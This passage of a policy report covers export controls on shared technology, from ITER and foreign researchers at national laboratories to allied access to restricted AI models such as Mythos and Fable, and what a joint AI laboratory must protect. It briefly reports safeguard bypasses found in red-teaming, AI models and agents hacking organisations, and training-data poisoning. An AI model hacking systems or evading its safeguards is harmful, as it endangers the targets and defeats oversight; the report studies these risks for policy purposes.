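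Suppose a pump contains a patented valve and a coating made by a secret recipe, both developed before the project. Other members may use the valve design free of charge in their public fusion programmes. The ITER Organization may learn the recipe if it needs it to repair the pump and promises to keep it confidential. But a member that wants the coating for its own reactor must negotiate with the maker, which may sell it finished pumps without sharing the recipe. That member would then depend on the maker even if no government considered the coating sensitive.

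Contractors must declare their background knowledge while they negotiate a contract, according to the ITER Organization's *Intellectual property*. Licences granted under the agreement continue after a member withdraws, so the other members keep the rights they already have.

An outside company that wants ITER documents normally has to apply through a member of the project. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Accessing ITER Information* sets out the American terms. The laboratory shares only material from the American part of the project, and only with entities licensed to do business in the United States. It will not release drafts or documents containing proprietary background knowledge. An officer of the company must sign a transfer agreement for export-controlled material. The laboratory refers requests for other members' documents to the ITER Organization.

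Despite these limits, ITER has shared more than 10,000 documents, according to Fusion Energy Insights' *3 Key Insights* (2026), a summary of a discussion with senior ITER staff. *3 Key Insights* also mentions ownership limits and sometimes slow processes, and advises companies not to make their plans depend on ITER's help.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested whether the project could continue with a member under sanctions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, soon suspended Russia's observer status. Russia is a full member of ITER, however, and Jan Panek, a European Commission official responsible for ITER, told the European Parliament that the agreement had no provision for excluding a signatory, Science|Business reported. Since 2017, any member except the European Union, which hosts the project, has been free to leave, but it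 would still owe its share of the construction cost.

European sanctions law also made it possible for the work to continue. Grigolli and Piacentini (2023) explain in *The Role of Nuclear Activities for Civil Purposes* that national authorities can authorise many otherwise banned transactions if they are necessary for civil nuclear cooperation, particularly research. A Russian component for ITER might need one authorisation because of what it is made of, and possibly another because it arrives on a Russian-flagged ship. Sanctions can therefore cause delays even if officials approve every request.

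Russia is still supplying parts to ITER. Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*, a Romanian news report from September 2026, puts the Russian contribution at 9.1 per cent. The contribution includes PF1, a large ring-shaped magnet that helps to shape the fuel, and gyrotrons, which heat it. In late 2025 Russia delivered the first of four test stands. According to Soha's *Nga giao thiết bị mở đường*, ITER's head of construction praised it as on time and within budget, though he had reason to be polite about a member's delivery.

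The effect on payments is harder to establish. As of 2023, the European Union had not frozen the assets of any body specifically involved in Russia's civil nuclear sector, so one possible legal obstacle was absent. Banks can still delay or refuse a lawful transfer, but Digi24 reports that Russia continues to provide funding as well as equipment.

Critics argue that Russia's continued membership undermines the sanctions. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet European Pravda, objects that Russian institutes gain access to advanced technology, some of it with military uses, and that the ITER Organization's legal immunities weaken oversight. The treaty gives some support to the complaint about immunities, because it lists areas where the organisation must still follow French law, such as nuclear safety, and sanctions are not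 among them. European exporters must still follow their own law when they send goods or technology to Russia. The line between civil and military work is also unclear. Grigolli and Piacentini mention a Russian physics institute that could pass for a civilian body but is on the European Union's list of military end users.

Expelling Russia would also have meant replacing its components and rewriting the agreement. In *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a question to the European Commission, the MEP Teodorescu Måwe (2025) called Russia's membership deeply problematic but accepted that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. The United States could remove Turkey from the F-35 programme because it controlled the programme and could find other suppliers, but no ITER member has that much power over the others.

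### What made ITER late

The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) describes the project's delays for members of Congress. The original plan was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a total cost of $10 billion. In 2016 the project postponed full operation to 2035, and in July 2024 it postponed it again to 2039. Each revision added about $5.2 billion. One cause of the latest increase was the decision to make the inner wall of tungsten instead of beryllium, which was expected to cost about $1 billion. The report's account of the delays does not mention export control.

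The Congressional Research Service gives practical reasons for the switch from beryllium to tungsten. The hot fuel erodes beryllium more easily, and beryllium is toxic to workers. The switch might look like an attempt to avoid export rules because beryllium has weapons uses, but the Service does not give that as a reason.

The way the members divided the work is a more plausible source of delay than export licensing. Most members supply finished components through their own agencies, and a late part from one can hold up assembly for all seven. As on the space station, the partners would probably have chosen a similar arrangement even without export controls. The 2005 American law that authorised participation required American firms to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components.

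Licensing may still have caused some delay. Maas mentioned customs as a reason to prepare and did not report that customs had stopped a part, but successful preparation leaves little evidence. The project's long delays from other causes could also have hidden shorter waits for licences.

### Why rivals could share the work

The members already shared much of the important knowledge when construction began. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States had completed a detailed engineering design together before the 2006 agreement, and the new members joined on the basis of that design. The agreement also requires the ITER Organization to publish its scientific results. Since each member builds its own components, it can supply them to the reactor and still keep many of its manufacturing secrets. Under these conditions, governments that distrust one another have been able to keep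 a joint project going for almost two decades, including more than four years of war in Ukraine, though they have not finished it on time.

It probably helped that no member expected ITER to give it a decisive advantage soon. That may be changing, because at least 45 companies are now trying to develop commercial fusion, 25 of them in the United States. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress may want to ask how far ITER gives American companies a strategic advantage. If members come to judge the project mainly by the advantage it gives their own companies, they will have more reason to withhold what they know.

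## Foreign researchers in sensitive laboratories

ITER's members protect many of their manufacturing secrets by building components in their own countries. A laboratory that employs people from several countries can't separate its knowledge by country, because colleagues learn from one another every day. American export controls therefore limit what a laboratory in the United States may show each foreign researcher, and Britain vets many foreign researchers before they start work there.

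### When showing something to a colleague needs a licence

American export law does not stop a laboratory from hiring a foreign scientist, but the deemed-export rule limits what the laboratory may show her. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, explain how a laboratory applies the rule.

The laboratory first checks a foreign researcher's legal status, because permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt. For anyone else, it must find out whether the technology is on the Commerce Department's control list and whether sending it to the researcher's home country would require a licence. If both are true and no exception applies, the laboratory needs a licence before it shows the researcher the technology. It may therefore need a licence to show a file to an Indian chemist but not to show the same file to a British one.

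BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) keep the rule that only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence counts. BIS therefore treats an Indian citizen who has since settled permanently in Britain as British, including when she comes to work in the United States. Boston College's *Key Definitions* notes that earlier citizenships also count under ITAR. The laboratory might therefore be able to show her a commercial laser without a licence, but need approval covering both Britain and India to show her a military one.

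A researcher's employer can matter as well. The Entity List names foreign organisations that are subject to special American restrictions. If an Indian engineer used to work for a listed organisation, BIS applies the ordinary rules for India. If he is only on sabbatical from it, the laboratory needs a licence to share any technology covered by the EAR with him, even technology it could freely share with other Indians, because BIS assumes that what he learns will reach his employer.

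Some applications must include a plan to keep the researcher away from the laboratory's other controlled technology. BIS expects the plan to cover physical and computer security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks. A manager who finds this too much trouble can give the work to an American instead, and that decision will not appear in licensing statistics as a delay or a refusal.

### Research meant for publication

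Most university science escapes these rules because researchers intend to publish it. The principle comes from the Reagan administration's directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which covers federally funded fundamental research, both basic and applied. The government can classify such research if it must stay secret. Otherwise, "no restrictions may be placed upon the conduct or reporting" of it, as quoted by the National Academies. Later officials reaffirmed the directive.

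Fundamental research is exempt because a laboratory gains little by hiding a result from a foreign student who could read it in a journal a few months later. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts what the research produces, but not controlled technology that someone releases to the researchers so that they can do it. If a university team tests a company's controlled sensor, every member may see the measurements, which the team will publish, but some may need a licence to read the company's unpublished design data.

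A contract can also remove the exemption. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Overview* (2020) says that research becomes subject to export control if staff sign a confidentiality agreement about it or let a sponsor decide which results they may publish. If a professor accepts such terms halfway through a project, a student who has worked on it for a year may then need a licence. The exemption gives universities a strong reason to refuse secrecy clauses, but it is of little help to a company that never planned to publish its methods.

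### Chinese nationals at the Energy Department's laboratories

The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories, which do weapons work and a great deal of open science. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the department to ban Chinese citizens from working there. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reports that the laboratories had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2024, not counting permanent residents. The senators were worried about the Genesis Mission, a programme launched in late 2025 to speed up AI development, in which the laboratories have a central role.

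Two of them, Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, wrote again in June. Their letter, published in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, gives the department's figures for fiscal 2025: about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely. Adding these figures would not give the number of people involved, since one scientist may use a facility many times.

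The senators mainly argue that vetting cannot settle whether someone is safe, since Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services on demand. This concern is serious because someone can become a risk after being vetted. A. Q. Khan may have decided to take centrifuge secrets only after he had started work, and a scientist with no wish to spy could later come under pressure from home. The senators also doubt that the department can vet so many people, especially when China conceals some of their ties to the Communist Party.

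Their numbers are much weaker evidence of harm, because they are counts of people with access, not of thefts. The signers of the June letter asked the department whether any Chinese nationals can see export-controlled technology, so they apparently did not know. In December 2025, House investigators counted more than 4,000 papers that American-funded researchers had written with colleagues at Chinese institutions. Anyone can read a published paper, so the more worrying loss would be whatever the researchers told each other but did not publish.

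Congress has so far proposed more restrictions than it has enacted. In March 2025, Lee and Cotton introduced a bill on access to the laboratories, but in June 2026 they said Democrats were blocking it in committee. A bill reported in August would bar citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from all 17 laboratories, according to RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026). According to Zakharova's *США могут запретить гражданам РФ и КНР доступ к нацлабораториям* (2026), the energy secretary could make exceptions after consulting counterintelligence officials, with 30 days' notice. Both are Russian state media accounts of a Washington Free Beacon report, so the details may be unreliable.

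A ban by nationality would be simple to administer and would protect against people whom vetting misses. It would also shut out scientists who do only open research. NASA's restrictions on work with China already hinder exchanges of public data.

### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain vets foreign researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Students and researchers from most countries need a certificate from the Foreign Office (FCDO) before they start postgraduate work in subjects that could help build advanced conventional weapons or weapons of mass destruction. The FCDO's official guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, exempts citizens of 38 countries, including the European Union's members, the United States, Japan and South Korea, but not China or India. A dual national needs no certificate if they have a valid passport from an exempt country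 and a visa linked to that passport.

Applicants list their past studies, jobs, publications and funding, name two referees, and describe the research they plan to do. A researcher must apply again if the project's scope, her job title or her employer changes, and a student must apply again if her main supervisor changes.

Refusals were once very rare. The refusal figures below and the application figure for 2022 come from Technology Times (2023), a Pakistani news site that drew on data obtained under Britain's freedom of information law. The application figures for 2017 and 2025 come from a minister's speech in a January 2026 parliamentary debate, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*.

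| Year | Applications | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 13 |
| 2017 | about 17,000 | – |
| 2020 | – | 128 |
| 2021 | – | 951 |
| 2022 | about 50,000 | 1,104 |
| 2025 | about 35,000 | – |

The scheme expanded in 2021 to cover employed researchers as well as students, but this explains only part of the increase. Students accounted for 839 of the refusals in 2022, more than six times the total for 2020. Even so, officials turned down only about one applicant in 45 that year. Those refused included five Chinese scientists at Imperial College London who had worked at British universities for years.

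The government will not say how many of those refused were Chinese. It told Parliament in 2023 that it publishes no decisions by country because the scheme treats all countries alike (UK Parliament, *China*, 2023).

Waiting times were at their worst around 2022. In November of that year, 3,382 applications were pending and the oldest had been waiting for 324 days, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* (2022). Waiting times had improved by 2025. Of the 33,945 applications that arrived between 1 January and 13 November, 670 (about 2 per cent) took longer than the target of 30 working days, according to the ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025). However, the most recent applications had not yet had time to miss the target.

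Wendy Chamberlain, the legislator who called the January debate, had heard of waits of up to six months. At the University of St Andrews, in her constituency, the scheme had affected the start dates of a tenth of the students who needed a certificate. That figure and the government's 2 per cent can both be right, because a student can miss the start of term even if officials meet their target. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2026) explains that the university will not confirm a student's place until she has the certificate. She cannot apply for a visa until her place is confirmed. Some applicants also leave too little time. Chamberlain's conclusion that the scheme delays thousands of people across the country is plausible, but it assumes that other universities resemble St Andrews.

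The Russell Group, which represents leading research universities, told Chamberlain that some researchers had gone to other countries and that large businesses had withdrawn from university projects because they could not wait. It had made the same complaint about the delays of 2021 and 2022, according to EdCentral. These reports are believable, but they include no count of lost projects, and the universities have an interest in faster approvals.

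Part of the wait comes from a shortage of experts who can judge whether a project is dangerous, which Times Higher Education's *Overseas researchers in limbo over UK security clearance delays* describes. Its later article, *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers*, covers more recent delays. The scheme officially has no fast track. But when a Syrian academic at St Andrews wanted to go home after his father's death, officials finished his check in about 14 days once they knew of his situation, according to the minister. As with American reviews for Ukraine, the normal wait seems to include time when nobody is working on the case.

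Other critics think the checks are too weak. The Henry Jackson Society, a British research group that takes a hard line on China, objects that officials cannot interview applicants about their answers and do not ask about military ties. It also contrasts the lack of recent British prosecutions for theft of university research with 14 American indictments in one year, though indictments are only accusations. After MI5 issued an alert about a Chinese institute's links to British universities, a legislator asked in October 2026 whether the government would reform the scheme. The minister replied that the government had no current plans to do so, and that universities remained responsible for checking their foreign partners (UK Parliament's *China General Technology Research Institute* (2026)).

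### Do stricter rules drive researchers away?

The most direct American evidence concerns the China Initiative, a federal programme of investigations that began in 2018. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traced scientists' movements through the institutions listed on more than 2.3 million papers, and found a steady increase in the number of Chinese-origin scientists returning from the United States to China. It also surveyed 1,300 Chinese-origin scientists in permanent or tenure-track jobs at American universities, and found widespread fear and anxiety that led them to consider leaving or to stop applying for federal grants.

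The survey shows that scrutiny affected people who were still in the country, although those who felt most strongly may have been the most likely to answer. The migration figures are harder to interpret because departures had been accelerating since about 2010, well before the programme, and China was offering scientists better laboratories and salaries. The programme also threatened people with investigation, which is more frightening than applying for a licence, so the results may overstate the effect of ordinary access rules.

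*Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) examines 1,078 computer science professors of Chinese descent at American universities. Their cumulative number has grown by around 10 per cent a year since 2000, and about half of them started after 2018. The study infers that tensions have damaged this group, especially its older members. But more hiring would also produce a large share of recent arrivals. The growth does not rule out harm either, because a count of current professors omits those who have left.

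British applications fell from about 50,000 in 2022 to 35,000 in 2025. The scheme may have deterred people, but changes in visa rules, fees and the number of university places could also explain the fall. Comparing subjects would be a better test. According to a professor quoted by Times Higher Education, computer science students need a certificate and statistics students do not, although the two fields overlap. If applications from China fell in computer science after 2021 but held up in statistics, the scheme would be a likely cause.

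### What the rules require of AI laboratories

The leading AI companies do not appear to publish their researchers' nationalities, so it is hard to say how many employees these rules could affect, but the number is probably large. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* describes China as the most important foreign source of computer scientists for the United States for at least two decades, mainly because Chinese graduate students stayed to work. Many of them will have since become citizens or permanent residents, which makes them exempt, as Linwei Ding was when he took Google's files.

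An American AI company must apply the same test as any other laboratory to the rest of its foreign staff. It may hire them, but it needs a licence before it shows them unpublished technology or source code that is on the control list for their country. It cannot rely on the fundamental-research exemption for a training method it intends to keep secret. If the method is not on the list, however, the company can usually share it with foreign employees without a licence, even if it is very valuable. The Commerce Department's 2025 control on model weights concerned trained models, but much of what colleagues teach one another is how to train the next one.

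In Britain, ATAS applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students. A Chinese researcher may therefore need clearance to study machine learning at a university and publish the results, but not to do similar work in secret for an AI company that sponsors no students.

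## Restricted AI models among allied governments since 2025

Until 2025, American export law had no rule specifically for trained AI models. In January of that year, the Biden administration introduced one that sorted countries by how freely they could receive the most powerful models. The next administration dropped it before companies had to comply. Even without the rule, allied governments could not count on access. When Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, British government testers published their findings about a week later. The European Union's cybersecurity agency did not test a version of the model until September.

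### The diffusion rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, limited exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that the rule added an entry to the Commerce Department's control list for the weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. Exporting such weights to any country would require a licence unless an exception applied.

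The rule did not cover published model weights, since anyone could download them. It also exempted any unpublished model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. This computing threshold would have risen as developers published more advanced models.

Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), another law firm's summary, describes how the rule ranked countries. The most favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 others: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve countries in western and northern Europe. American officials believed these governments had measures to stop advanced technology from being passed on. Membership of NATO or the European Union did not guarantee a place in the group, and Poland, which belongs to both, was left out.

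| Group | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 favoured countries | No licence needed if the storage site met set security standards | Almost unrestricted |
| Most other countries, including some NATO members, Israel and Singapore | Licence normally refused | Licence normally granted up to a national limit |
| China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Licence normally refused | Licence normally refused |

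A company's treatment depended on where it wanted to keep the weights and where it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters. A British company could have received weights at a secure data centre in India without a licence, but an Indian company would have needed one there, and officials would normally have refused it.

Showing controlled weights to a foreign employee in the United States would have counted as a deemed export, but the rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the favoured countries. According to ArentFox Schiff, the exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality. A scientist on loan from an allied government might not have qualified, because she would not be the company's permanent employee.

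The United States also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. A French company that trained a large enough unpublished model on controlled chips would have had to follow American rules to export the weights, even if no American had worked on the model. Gibson Dunn thought few advanced models would fall outside this claim, but doubted the United States could enforce it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Industry and some allies had protested against the rule. The licence requirement for weights never applied in practice, so nobody can measure how long allies would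 have waited for licences.

### Exporting weights in late 2026

The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although the department had said it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule removed the entry on 19 November 2026. The same rule removed the claim over weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

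As of late 2026, the Commerce list has no entry for model weights, and an American company does not appear to need a licence to send them to an ally simply because the model is powerful. The EAR's restrictions on particular destinations, users and uses still apply. The department can also write confidentially to a single company, requiring a licence to export a particular item, so a company that is free to share its weights with an ally could suddenly need a licence to do so.

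### Using a model, testing it and holding its weights

Governments can use a restricted model without receiving a copy. They send questions over the internet to the AI company's computers, which return the model's answers. The company can record what users ask, block dangerous requests and end access at any time. For Claude Fable 5, which it released to the general public in June 2026, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

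Official testers may need more than this. A model with safeguards refuses some requests, so testers who want to know everything it could do for an attacker who got past the safeguards need a version without them. To find out whether the safeguards work, testers need the version customers will use and enough time to attack it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before its release. The company can keep the model on its own computers during either kind of test.

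A government that held the weights could run the model on its own computers, remove the safeguards and keep using it after a dispute with the company or the US government. No allied government appears to have received the weights of Mythos or GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. The negotiations over these models seem to have been about use and testing. In this respect, a government that uses a model through an interface has less control than an F-35 partner, which at least has the aircraft on its own airfield.

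### Anthropic chooses who may use Mythos

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Anthropic picked 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and admitted about 40 other organisations that it did not name. It was therefore unclear from the announcement how many of the unnamed organisations were foreign, or whether any were banks or financial regulators.

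AISI was able to test Mythos Preview almost at once. It concluded that the model was a significant advance in cyber capability, but could not say with certainty whether the model could successfully attack well-defended systems. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the institute had already acted on its findings.

Other European governments knew much less. POLITICO spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked, but the agency could not test it. The BSI's head, Claudia Plattner, said that the possible arrival of such tools on the open market raised serious questions of national and European security and sovereignty.

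Daniel Privitera, who founded a German AI non-profit, told POLITICO that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also spoke to POLITICO and objected that companies were deciding how to handle such risks when regulators should be. Giving a European agency access would meet Privitera's complaint but not Bengio's, because the company would still make the decision.

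Anthropic had a reasonable security argument for keeping the list of users short. Each additional user adds a risk of misuse or leaks, and when an American company repairs a flaw in widely used software, European customers who install the update get the repair too. But European agencies could not use the model to look for flaws in software that only they ran. They also had to plan their defences against a tool they had not been able to examine.

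### An offer to the European Union

In May 2026 the European Union gained access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, an OpenAI model. Late that month, after lobbying from Brussels, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The two sides then argued for months over the type and extent of ENISA's access.

According to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*, which drew on a CNBC report, Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed Washington's permission to share the model, and the Commission raised the matter with American officials. Mint adds that the United States was said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general because it wanted to keep its lead in AI, but the article does not attribute this claim to anyone, so the motive is uncertain. If Anthropic did ask for permission before June, Washington was influencing which allies could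 use the model before it had issued any formal order.

### Eighteen days in June

On Friday 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. It switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

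The suspension of Fable was therefore legally a restriction on foreign access, but the concern behind it seems to have been about safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that an Amazon researcher had found a way around Fable's protections and that Amazon's chief executive told officials, who feared that attackers might use it. A rule about foreigners did not fit this danger well, because an American criminal could have used the same method. Commerce may have chosen an export order because it already had the power to issue one and could do so immediately.

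Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it says that officials gave it only verbal evidence and that their letter did not explain the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

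The order made no exception for allies. Under its terms, even the British officials who had helped test Fable's safeguards would have needed a licence to use the model. The order was also much stricter about staff than the diffusion rule. A British or Canadian researcher at Anthropic could not use the company's two newest models unless she was a US permanent resident or the company obtained a licence.

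Some organisations kept their existing access because the order named only the two new models. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the cybersecurity firm Dragos and the network company Cisco could still use the preview version. She also says that ENISA was cut off, but ENISA was still negotiating in June, so it probably lost the prospect of access rather than existing access.

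About two weeks after the order, the department let a list of American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. On 30 June it withdrew the rest of the order, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, coordinate its safety standards and release procedures with the American government, and report malicious activity immediately.

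During the suspension, the French research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that this "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and other advanced sciences. IO+ says that many European institutions had already built the two models into their research and suffered severe disruption. This is hard to believe, because the models had only just come out and IO+ gives no examples of projects that stopped. Baptiste's warning about the future is easier to accept, since a laboratory that did rely on such a model could lose it in an afternoon through a decision made in another country, and its contract with the company would be of little help.

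### Is using a model an export?

The order also raised the legal question of whether giving any foreign user access to an American model is a deemed export. Users receive the model's answers but never see its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a deemed export, because the law requires a "release" of technology or source code, and the Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule already excludes object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

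Commerce could answer that a model's replies reveal more than they seem to, because a rival can send the model enormous numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Lawfare, a legal website, adds that answers that would help someone carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. That would be a reason to block those answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if the company's filters could not block them reliably.

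The department probably had a stronger legal case for restricting Anthropic's foreign staff than for restricting its foreign customers. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving a foreign employee direct access to the weights is likely to be a release. Yet the foreign staff got their access back before the customers did.

A customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department withdrew it a week later. It is still unsettled how far American export law covers remote use of a model or a chip. The November rule that removed the entry for weights has since raised the question for chips by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that rent out more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to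 advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

### What ENISA was waiting for

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

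| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| April | Selected companies use Mythos Preview and AISI tests it | Anthropic |
| May | European Union gets GPT-5.5 Cyber | OpenAI; any American government role is unclear |
| Late May | Anthropic offers Mythos to ENISA | Anthropic, which reportedly needed American permission |
| 12 June | Foreign nationals need a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department; Anthropic then switched both off for everyone |
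| About 26 June | Listed American organisations get Mythos 5 back | Commerce Department |
| 30 June | Licence requirement ends | Commerce Department, after Anthropic accepted conditions |
| By 10 September | ENISA tests Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission; any American government role is unclear |

ENISA got the model about five months after Anthropic announced the preview, and a little over three months after the company's offer. The licence requirement was in force for 18 days, about a sixth of the time between the offer and delivery. ENISA then waited another ten weeks when no licence was needed. Formal export control therefore directly caused only a small part of the delay.

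The order's indirect effect may have been larger. Bloomberg reported that the American restrictions complicated the negotiations, and that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved after Washington eased them. Anthropic had just promised to coordinate its releases with the American government and had reason not to surprise it. But the company and the Commission had disagreed about the terms since May, and they would probably have had some of that argument without any order. The parties have not made enough public to show how much of the ten weeks was due to Washington and how much to the bargaining.

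BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a French news report of 11 September, says that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had released Astra only that month, so any wait after the release lasted only days. American policy evidently did not prevent a European agency from getting a powerful new American model quickly.

That makes it more likely that something particular to Mythos or to the talks with Anthropic caused much of the delay. The comparison is limited because ENISA may have received a more restricted form of Astra, OpenAI had already dealt with the European Union over GPT-5.5 Cyber, and Washington may have become more relaxed about foreign testing after June.

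The case for giving allied agencies access also grew stronger over the summer. Anthropic said in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and in August OpenAI reported that its agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share models. Such incidents are a reason to limit who can run these models, but they also give the governments that have to defend against these attacks a reason to want to test the models first.

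A Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA's access does not extend to Mythos 5.1, the latest version. Bloomberg's source said that Britain's AISI had not received it either, even though the institute had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original.

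## What a joint AI laboratory would have to share and protect

The European officials who waited for Mythos wanted to test a finished model. Governments that set up a joint AI laboratory would be paying to build models, so they would also have to agree on who may hold a copy of each model and who may learn how to build the next one. The laboratory could guard the model files, but much of the knowledge of how to train the models would be in the heads of its staff.

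### Six assets

| Asset | How it could leak | What it is worth to a member |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone copies the file | A working model at once, with no further research |
| Research secrets | Conversations, documents, screens, staff who change jobs | Better and cheaper models for years, if the member has the means to train them |
| Training data | Someone copies it | Little where the data is public, much where experts have labelled it |
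| Code | Laptops, shared repositories, AI coding assistants | Less engineering work, and many research secrets in written form |
| Chip-cluster designs | Suppliers, builders, maintenance staff | Help with building a data centre of its own |
| Findings about dangerous capabilities | A single sentence | Warning of an attack, or help in carrying one out |

Model weights are worth most to a member that wants results immediately. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, and a thief would save nearly all of that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that a developer cannot recall weights it has published, and the same is true of stolen weights.

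Research secrets can improve every later model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed falls by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, in a year. A member that learned a year's worth of unpublished improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power, provided it had the chips, data and engineers to use them.

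One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had learned this technique before its publication could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful, even though learning it would not have given them a model.

Members would probably rank these assets differently. A country with modest data centres and no large AI company could run a finished model but do little with a training method. A country whose companies compete with the laboratory might care more about the method, because those companies could use it as soon as a researcher brought it home.

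Most training data is already public. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the expensive part is data labelled by experts, which companies usually produce and keep to themselves. Governments and their domestic firms might lend a joint laboratory their own datasets, and some would expect the laboratory to keep them from the other members.

Data can also be used to attack the laboratory, because text that looks harmless may teach a model to misbehave later. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose isolating all outside data until it passes screening. They accept that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks when the attacker is skilled. A joint laboratory would also have to screen its own members' contributions, which some members might take as an insult.

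Source code contains many research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may show a researcher material from a project she has no permission to see. A joint laboratory would also have to share parts of its chip-cluster designs, like those Linwei Ding took from Google, with its suppliers and builders.

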